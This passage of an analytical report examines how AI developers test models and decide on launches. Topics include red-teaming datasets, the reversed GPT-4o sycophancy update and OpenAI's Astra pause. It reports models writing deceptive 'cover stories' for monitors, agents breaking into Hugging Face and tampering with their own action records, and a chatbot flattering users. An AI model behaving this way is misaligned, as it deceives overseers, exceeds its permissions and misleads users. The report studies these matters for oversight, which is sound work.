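Finally, the team combined ratings from experts, developers and the automated judge. The experts were supposed to rate whole conversations and justify each score, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them roughly how an expert would apply the criteria. Their ratings were probably good enough to catch obvious errors, but developers would be likely to miss subtle errors in teaching advice. Szymanski and colleagues do not report any test of how closely the developers' ratings matched the experts'.

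The developers also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on new conversations would have been, because with enough attempts they might find instructions that happened to fit the conversations they had already used. The technical lead noticed that adding something else to the instructions could change the scores.

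The developers then used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead explained. Discounting such criteria makes sense when comparing two models, which was one of the team's aims. But it is a poor way to choose safety tests, because a rare failure on a criterion that models nearly always pass may be the most serious one. At W1REsys, the small software company that tested from a whiteboard, a manager had similarly reinterpreted what it meant to pass a test when a release was close.

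By this stage, the team could say how its chatbot compared with a standard model on the criteria where the two differed, but it had much less basis for saying that a consultant would approve of the chatbot's advice. The developers understood and discussed many of these limitations, so they had not gradually forgotten that something was wrong. The stakes were also modest, since bad advice was more likely to lead to an awkward class than an injury.

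Szymanski and colleagues observed one small team, and their fieldwork ended before people were using the product. They do not show that the chatbot gave bad advice. Szymanski had already published on the limitations of automated judges, so she may have been especially alert to them. But several of the decisions she describes are easy to miss from outside. A survey could have established that the team used artificial data, expert criteria and an automated judge, which would have sounded quite thorough.

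### Prompts meant to provoke harm

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. With language models, it usually involves writing prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Researchers collect these prompts into data sets, which others reuse to test new models or new methods of attack. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused such data sets.

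Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students, and all had a background in computer science. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed, so the findings are mostly about academic red-teaming. The researchers chose interviews partly because companies keep this work confidential, as academics usually do until they publish.

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for ones that break the model. They commonly measured progress by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. To calculate it, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. People who reused a data set mostly kept its categories and rarely questioned them.

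Even so, they made many judgements of their own. One participant chose mostly prompts about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known data set because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. A third participant's team, which was building a data set about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. These choices may all have been sensible, but a reader cannot tell from an attack success rate what they were.

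The size of a data set can also be misleading. BeaverTails, a popular data set, contains more than 100 harmful actions, but a participant who reused it found that most were rewordings of the same few. A model could do well on many such prompts without being tested on many different dangers.

Conversation was one of the main things missing from these tests. Nineteen participants focused on single prompts, although people normally talk to a chatbot over several turns. Another participant had found that a model may refuse a dangerous request made directly but grant it after a conversation that hides the purpose, which single-prompt tests cannot detect.

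Local circumstances also tended to be left out. One participant working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his own country. Participants rarely asked whom an answer might harm, and usually had a generic user in mind rather than a child or an older person, for whom the same answer might be more dangerous.

None of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. One said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Without such a person, a team would struggle to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one that only sounds dangerous, and may count both as successful attacks.

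Like the chatbot team, most participants relied heavily on automated judges, although they trusted human judgement more. They had some good reasons, such as the volume of material. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. Eight participants included some human checking, though most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing the people who did it. Participants complained that an automated judge could give the same prompt different scores.

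This narrow approach is defensible because single prompts are easy to test, and reusing a familiar data set lets researchers compare a new attack fairly with earlier ones. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting percentage as a measure of how safe a model is for the people who will use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues study how people interact with computers, so their emphasis on context is unsurprising. Still, the absence of outside experts and the heavy use of single prompts are facts about their sample that do not depend on this perspective.

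Commercial red-teaming may be different, but there is little independent evidence. Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, complain that outside researchers have few opportunities to study it. All four work at Microsoft Research, and their essay is not based on fieldwork. They compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when platforms asked their own engineers and other employees to decide which posts were harmful. Those employees often underestimated harms to women and minorities. The comparison is a good reason to check whether commercial red teams also underestimate these harms, but it does not show that they do.

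### A safety test written in Hindi

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, paid an Indian organisation called Tattle Civic Tech to produce 2,000 prompts in Hindi about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle recruited 23 people, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, rather than translating English prompts by machine. The recruits used Hindi in everyday life and knew these harms from their own experience or their work.

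*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes six 90-minute online workshops held by Tattle, where small groups discussed reported crimes and stereotypes about particular communities. Other contributors or Tattle's staff later turned these discussions into prompts, so people could contribute what they knew even if they were uncomfortable typing in a shared document. Someone who has never written down how an insult works in a particular town may still explain it easily when another person brings up a similar case.

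The contributors could also question the categories. They argued that the test should cover sexual violence and not just sex-related crimes, which matters where the law does not treat an assault as a crime. Contributors to a related project, a list of abusive words in four languages, pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested a new label for this. The chatbot team's experts, by contrast, had mostly edited wording, partly because they had little time and could not see the effects of a change.

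This approach took more care and money than ordinary data work. Tattle limited the time contributors spent with hateful material and arranged counselling for them. It paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India, and later divided the rest of the contributor budget among them. If all 23 had attended every workshop, their total pay would have been only about $4,200, excluding counselling and Tattle's own staff. Even so, MLCommons funded the project as a pilot, and Tattle expected funders to consider a larger version too expensive.

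It is less clear how much the test improved. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did not analyse the prompts, so they cannot say whether these exposed failures that translated ones would have missed. Chandhiramowuli had also helped to define the two hazards and refine the method, which gave her excellent access but made her less detached from the work. A fairly simple experiment would settle the question by running Tattle's prompts and a translated set on the same models and having Hindi speakers who had worked on neither set judge the answers.

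Such a test also goes out of date, because people invent new slurs and coded expressions. Tattle would have to keep asking contributors for help, but several were journalists who had faced physical violence and did not regard online abuse as their biggest concern. Most contributors also preferred to let Tattle decide who could use the data.

### Choices that leave no record

Programmers usually keep a detailed history of changes to their code, and some machine-learning teams also keep a diary, as Meta did when it trained its language model OPT. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Wu (2024) argues that these records omit much of what an auditor would need to know. He proposes an *ethnographic audit trail*, a running account of a project's decisions kept by a social scientist or ethicist inside the team.

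Wu based the proposal on fieldwork from October to December 2023 at a foundation that trains diplomats. Its AI laboratory in Belgrade was building a system to write reports on international conferences. The foundation's director had wanted to automate the handling of diplomatic knowledge long before the technology existed, and he asked for a system that would handle the whole reporting process. The developers therefore had to break reporting into steps a machine could follow. These steps left out things a human reporter might do spontaneously, such as emailing a speaker to ask what they meant.

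The developers also had to decide what a summary was. A linguist taught them to see a conference session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide the answers into key points and supporting facts. The developers told the system to produce summaries in that form. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same conference for years, mostly wanted to know what was new. Wu then drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion, based on the few he had attended, and used them to write instructions for the system.

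Someone reading the code later could find these instructions but would probably not learn that one set came from a debater and another from an intern, or what else the team had considered. A summary can meet the team's definition of accuracy and still leave out the one remark an experienced reporter would have noticed.

The laboratory's system searched for passages that resembled a user's question, but it could not tell whether a politician had been in office when making a statement. It might therefore present a personal opinion as a country's official position and mislead a diplomat. The developers discussed this as a performance problem. Wu concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical. That is probably too sweeping, since some decisions about code affect nobody outside the team, but he is right that an auditor searching only for discussions labelled "ethics" would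 have missed this discussion.

An ethnographic audit trail would be expensive. Software can log every changed line of code, but no observer could explain the background to each one, so the observer would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the changes that matter. Wu also found that access depended on skill, because developers trusted newcomers with more when they could help more with programming. He got in partly because he could code a little, and the foundation was paying him as an intern. He accepts that the method would be hard to use at scale and recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses of AI. Nobody had yet tested it as an auditing method.

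Another difficulty is that an observer useful enough for a team to let in may shape the system, as Wu did with his flowcharts, and then have to audit their own work.

It would take less work for developers to note, next to each score, what they originally wanted to measure and what they used instead. The chatbot team could have recorded on a single page that it had no real consultations, that nobody had checked the artificial conversations directly, and that developers had taken over the ratings from experts. This would not replace an observer, because people can only write down the substitutions they notice. The developers in Belgrade might not have thought to mention that their idea of a summary came from a debater.

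## What outsiders can see of work inside frontier AI laboratories

Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no published ethnography from inside a frontier AI laboratory, although one may exist. Without one, readers have no account of work at OpenAI or Anthropic comparable to Perlow's record of the printer engineers' working days or Both's notes from the back seat in Berlin.

The closest work seems to be by Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale. According to *Spencer Kaplan*, a profile from NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, his dissertation draws on fieldwork among machine-learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They often describe the systems they build as beyond comprehension and control. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Spencer Marc Kaplan* records a grant he won in April 2024 to observe them at industry sites and outside work. The Foresight Institute's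 *Spencer Kaplan* lists the ethnography as still in progress. None of these pages names the companies he visited.

Outsiders have trouble getting access to frontier laboratories. In the study by Szymanski and her colleagues, an ethnographer closely followed a language-model team for 12 weeks, but the team was three developers at a university. AI safety researchers also seldom study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 93.8 per cent relied on automated metrics, about 1 per cent studied people and 0.4 per cent audited a system. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most thought research on people was valuable, but they lacked time, funding and access to participants. Both papers are mainly about the people AI affects, so studies of the engineers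 who build it are presumably even rarer.

Technology companies hire their own ethnographers, but these researchers may not have a say in what the company releases. Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) warns that companies can use them as a rubber stamp.

### Around the laboratories

For a 2024 study of the AI safety community, Ahmed and colleagues observed places such as online forums and prize competitions. They began the work at Princeton in spring 2022. They wanted to know how the community's ideas were moving people, money and research, as one team member explains in Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023). They concluded that the community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions", a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026).

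This is useful background if laboratories recruit from the community, because shared assumptions may affect which dangers their staff look for. But people write forum posts for an audience, and a researcher can learn from them what someone thinks about the end of the world, but not whether that person reruns suspicious tests at work. The fieldwork also began before ChatGPT came out, when the laboratories were much smaller.

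Journalists can get closer to the work. Karen Hao, for example, has reported from OpenAI's offices and written a book about the company. But companies can tightly limit what a visitor sees. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* reports that all but two of Anthropic's ten floors were closed to outsiders, and that even on an open floor someone escorted the writer to the bathroom. An ethnographer with a desk at the company would see far more, but journalists usually have more freedom to publish.

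They also tend to ask different questions. Jasmine Sun, who calls her reporting on the AI industry an "anthropology of disruption", discussed the motives of people building frontier AI in an interview with Qureshi, ranging from optimism about humanity to a belief in building its worthy successor. Such beliefs probably influence how people judge risks, but they are only distantly related to the details of a particular launch.

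### More than two dozen unnamed sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

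According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees at more than one company thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

Two dozen sources is a large number for testimony of this kind, and too many to dismiss as a few people with grudges. But the article does not break them down by company or separate employees from outsiders, and "many employees" could mean almost any number. Mills does not identify the tests in which the models proved hard to control. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

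Other evidence supports part of this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company clearly has stronger models than those it sells. Anthropic had also disclosed in August that its staff used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, so the existence of a strong unreleased model is poor evidence that anyone considers it too dangerous.

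The companies' replies to Mills were mostly about policy. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply helps establish how many staff share the fear. The article is probably most useful to future researchers as a guide to what to ask, such as who saw the control tests and what they wrote down afterwards.

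### Safeguards on internal models

In an October 2026 press article, *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported that laboratories often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Her source was a briefing in Washington on 29 September by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank. Chan said that the models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He called this "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but did not say which.

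This claim does not appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Chan and Manning had published the day before with 20 co-authors. If it did, it would be close to an admission, because the co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

The paper's account is less dramatic than Chan's remark at the briefing, but two senior insiders put their names to it. It says that much of the evidence policymakers need exists only inside the companies, which use new systems internally first. Some companies track how far they have automated their own research, but their reporting is incomplete and uneven. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report.

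Statements from the companies give Chan's remark some support. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. However, testers have good reason to remove safeguards if they want to see the worst a model can do, and neither statement shows how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work.

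### Published numbers and published promises

Companies have begun to publish figures about their internal use of AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, complain that the disclosures are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company chooses its own measures. Some of the figures they collected show the problem:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
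| How much of the research do AI agents do? | AI "leads" 26% of AI research and development work | Agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday |
| How much agent activity do people check? | About 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag | Implied 0.001–0.01% of internal coding runs escalated for review |

An outsider cannot tell from this table which company has automated more of its research or checks it more carefully. The figures do show the scale of review. Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, and people read about one in a million at most. But these figures would be the same whether reviewers studied each transcript for a day or skimmed it, and they don't show whether reviewers have become used to a kind of behaviour that once alarmed them.

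An ethnographer who did get in could no longer see most of the work by watching the staff, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. But people still set the overall direction and made the important launch decisions, and a fieldworker could observe them doing both.

Outsiders can look for an account of such decisions in the companies' safety frameworks, which are their published commitments on dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54. The researchers belong to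 SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework that came third. They graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding. More importantly, the researchers graded only the documents, so a careful company with a vague framework could score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. The researchers mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the model card should have been public, but they could not have noticed a skipped internal check.

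The result also depends on what the graders read. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which considered other evidence as well, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. According to *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the International AI Safety Report also found companies' commitments hard to verify from outside.

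Even someone inside a laboratory would have trouble telling whether it was following its framework, because the wording is so loose. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Debono's team could compare what nurses did with a fixed list of official steps, but hardly anything counts as a departure from a policy that lets the company do whatever it considers appropriate.

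Asking the companies directly has revealed little more. A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked whether they managed the risks of internal models as strictly as those of released ones. OpenAI's answer referred to its public framework, under which models at the "Critical" capability level need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company releases them. This describes a policy, but not what staff do with a model just below that level. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment.

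A presidential commission forced the release of engineers' memos at NASA. AI laboratories probably have even richer records, because so much of their work happens in written messages and code reviews, but nothing on the scale of NASA's files is public.

The Hugging Face break-in prompted an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Its title gives its subject as the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An inquiry like the one into the Challenger disaster would also have examined what the staff knew and when. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent auditors inside AI companies, as they already require inspectors at nuclear plants. Both laboratories have recently admitted a few embedded evaluators voluntarily.

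### Whether older disasters are a guide

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers often reason from industries with longer records. Kroll and colleagues argue for this approach. Their main point is that common measures of model performance, such as the "AUC" in their title, test one component of a system. Safety depends on how the parts, the people and their incentives fit together, so accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A model that does well on every benchmark can therefore still be part of a dangerous system.

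One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A laboratory could make the same mistake by testing a model under one set of conditions and using it under another. Chan raised this possibility at the Washington briefing, saying that published evaluations might not represent how companies had used their models.

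Kroll and colleagues also list conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". They say these conditions are widespread in the technology sector and that workers will recognise them. That is plausible, but the list is drawn only from disasters, so it lacks comparison cases. They say the hazards in such cases were well known beforehand but not acted on. This description fits Boisjoly's warnings better than the earlier years, when NASA's engineers agreed that the boosters were safe. An investigator who looked only for ignored warnings at an AI company could miss a mistaken judgment that everyone there shared.

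One objection to the comparison is that AI models change much faster. NASA and Thiokol worked on essentially the same joint for almost a decade. By METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, so staff may have little time to get used to one model's faults before the next model replaces it. But the same type of fault can persist from one model to the next, and staff can get used to that. Stelling and colleagues raise a more serious worry that older industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some AI accidents might be irreversible.

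AI companies also lack an agreed standard of safety. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that nobody could set a meaningful figure like this for keeping advanced AI in line with human values, because there are no past failure rates, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and no stable system to measure. Some companies judge their risks relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Independent checking also seems rare. In a pilot review of ten research papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside test of its main claim, though the sample is tiny.

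The hardest difference to overcome is that the makers of a general-purpose model cannot fully specify how it will behave. People can ask it almost anything, so no finite set of tests covers every use. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which makes a pass less reassuring. Unlike the O-rings that misled NASA's engineers, an AI system may try to mislead people. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attempted to tamper with the records of their own actions.

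That makes it harder to accept Kroll and colleagues' view that questions about risk "from AI" itself are a distraction. But in the same incident, people had also switched off safeguards, and monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The older disasters would lead an investigator to look for these kinds of failure.

Navaie does not reject those industries either, and keeps their principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when failure would be worse. The objections apply mostly to borrowing failure rates and test methods, and much less to borrowing questions such as who hears bad news and who can stop a launch. If anything, the objections make these questions more important, because when nobody can say exactly what a product should do, the staff have to decide whether a strange result matters, and they have less to compare it with than Thiokol's engineers did.

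## OpenAI: testing, launch decisions and staff judgement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in most of its tests, although some of its testers had doubts about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an account of what had gone wrong. For most other questions about how OpenAI's staff work, outsiders rely on former employees and on journalists, whose sources are often anonymous.

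### An update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's statement on its April update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. *Sycophancy* here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, so even a subtle change in tone could affect many people.

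The flattery came from training. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, staff added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes, including this one, had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

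Before the launch, OpenAI had four main ways of finding out that something was wrong:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Included no specific test for sycophancy |
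| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

Staff call the spot checks "vibe checks". The people who do them know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but also rely on taste. In April, some of them worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results elsewhere and chose to launch because the users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown clearly that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed its standing instructions late that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

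The trial was a poor way to detect this fault because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then as one measure of its quality, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and evaluation. The testers' unease was better evidence on this point, but they had not quantified it, just as Roger Boisjoly had not quantified his warning about cold on the night before the Challenger launch.

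Only part of the missing knowledge was tacit, though. The testers may not have been able to say what was bothering them, but somebody at OpenAI could probably have written a test for it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's researchers were working on related problems, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on the model, but that research had not yet become part of the launch process. Uber had a similar gap when it trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers but did not account for jaywalkers in its software.

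OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the statement does not cover what the testers had thought of the others. Overruling them was a serious mistake if they rarely complained, but it was less careless than it looks in hindsight if they often felt that a new model was slightly off and it usually turned out fine. A researcher with access to the testers' notes could quickly find out which was the case.

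OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would let staff block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, based on testers' impressions alone, even when the measured results looked good.

This last promise matters most because the next fault may be one that nobody has named yet, which a test for sycophancy could miss. It is also the hardest to verify, because OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, or how strongly. A manager facing a deadline could acknowledge the testers' impressions and launch anyway without clearly breaking the promise.

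The statement is fairly trustworthy about the order of events, because it contains admissions the company did not have to make. But it leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone argued against it, and it does not mention a deadline.

### Shorter testing times

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One anonymous employee thought they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

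In April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

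These press reports rely mostly on unnamed people, but OpenAI did not deny in either case that testing had become quicker. Its explanation is partly reasonable, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But automated tests find only what people have thought to look for, and their results looked good for the sycophantic update too. Some problems also take time to find because a tester has to get to know the model, as safety drivers do with a self-driving car, and automation does not speed that up.

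The two newspapers' reports support the claim that launch dates helped determine how long testers had to examine a model. Neither newspaper showed that a dangerous model had reached the public because of a rushed test.

Some insiders complained about priorities more generally. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems under human control, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded his team the same month. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that, according to Fortune, the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. A lack of computing power can prevent a safety team from running its experiments even when no launch date is pressing.

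### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson made a broader argument in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, just after resigning from OpenAI. Unlike the sources in the November Axios report, he wrote under his own name. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was therefore well placed to see what happens in the last weeks before a model comes out.

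Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces long passages of the essay from TechCrunch's coverage. Robinson describes OpenAI's method, which the company calls "iterative deployment", as trial and error. The company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argues that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

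The first half of this argument is almost true by definition, since nobody can learn from errors without making some. The important question is whether the company can correct them afterwards. OpenAI corrected the sycophantic update by withdrawing it within a few days, although some users may have taken bad advice in the meantime. It could not undo the Hugging Face break-in by restoring an earlier version. Bot Mutiny also reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of records for other things its agents might have done without permission.

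OpenAI has a reasonable defence of learning from use. In its statement on sycophancy, the company argues that it cannot predict every problem and that subtle ones often appear only when people use a model. The April episode supports this, because ordinary users found in a weekend what several kinds of test had missed. But this defence suits products whose faults are reversible, and it is much weaker for agents that can break into other companies' computers.

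Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He writes that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. This is one person's experience of a large company, and OpenAI could easily refute it by naming employees with that background. Hiring such people would not solve everything, but they would know how to design and rehearse a shutdown procedure.

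One incident suggests that OpenAI needed this. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, reports that after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards following Hugging Face, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, which continued for two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. The retelling is sensational in tone, so its wording deserves some caution. If the incident happened as described, the delay may mean that nobody saw the alarm, or that staff saw it and were unsure whether to believe it, and these two failures would need very different remedies.

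Robinson's testimony about schedule pressure resembles what fieldworkers found elsewhere. He writes that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Perlow's printer engineers had the same trouble, as urgent work kept displacing work that would have prevented the next emergency. Robinson does not describe anyone ordering staff to skip a test, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. His account is more believable because he is not blaming a few villains.

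He also had an interest in being heard, and acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. His claim that the culture is "broken" is much harder to check than his statements about particular events, because it covers a large organisation and he could not have known every team in it well.

Other employees' silence is only weak evidence against Robinson. Shortly before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation, and the dismissals may have been justified. Even so, employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed over a leak will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

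Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training and training them to complete tasks responsibly. He added that OpenAI would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". His reply does not address Robinson's complaints about haste or the lack of staff from other dangerous industries. But the claim about pausing is specific enough to check, and there is good evidence for it.

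### What the framework required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff check for these before releasing a model that might be at the frontier of what AI can do. According to 新智元, Robinson led the drafting of the version in force when he left.

OpenAI described no departure from this procedure in its account of the sycophantic update. Staff did not have to rule out sycophancy before a launch, and no rule required them to stop one because testers had doubts. Even the tests for deception and made-up facts were used mainly to track progress and did not directly block launches. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not require anyone to check for it before release, so an auditor looking for broken rules would probably have approved the launch.

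A better test of the framework came in August 2026, when following it was expensive. On 7 August, OpenAI's statement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the results of internal tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had concluded the night before that they "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". SiliconANGLE explains that, under the framework, a model is a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further protections.

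The company did slow down, as both its own statements and the press record:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Company statement and press report |
| By 10 August | Paused some internal work on Astra | Press report |
| 18 August | Said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | Company statement to reporters |
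| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold | Company statement, quoted in the press |
| Around 1 October | Shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests | Press report |

OpenAI had been using *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, when it made GPT-4o too flattering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it would first run smaller-scale training to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, several other Astra projects had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

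The Astra pause is strong evidence that OpenAI sometimes lets safety interfere with its plans. Leaving a frontier laboratory's computers idle or diverting them is extremely expensive, and competitors keep working in the meantime. *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (Paganini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time an AI laboratory had publicly slowed a model's development because of cybersecurity. OpenAI acted because staff could not rule out the danger, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail.

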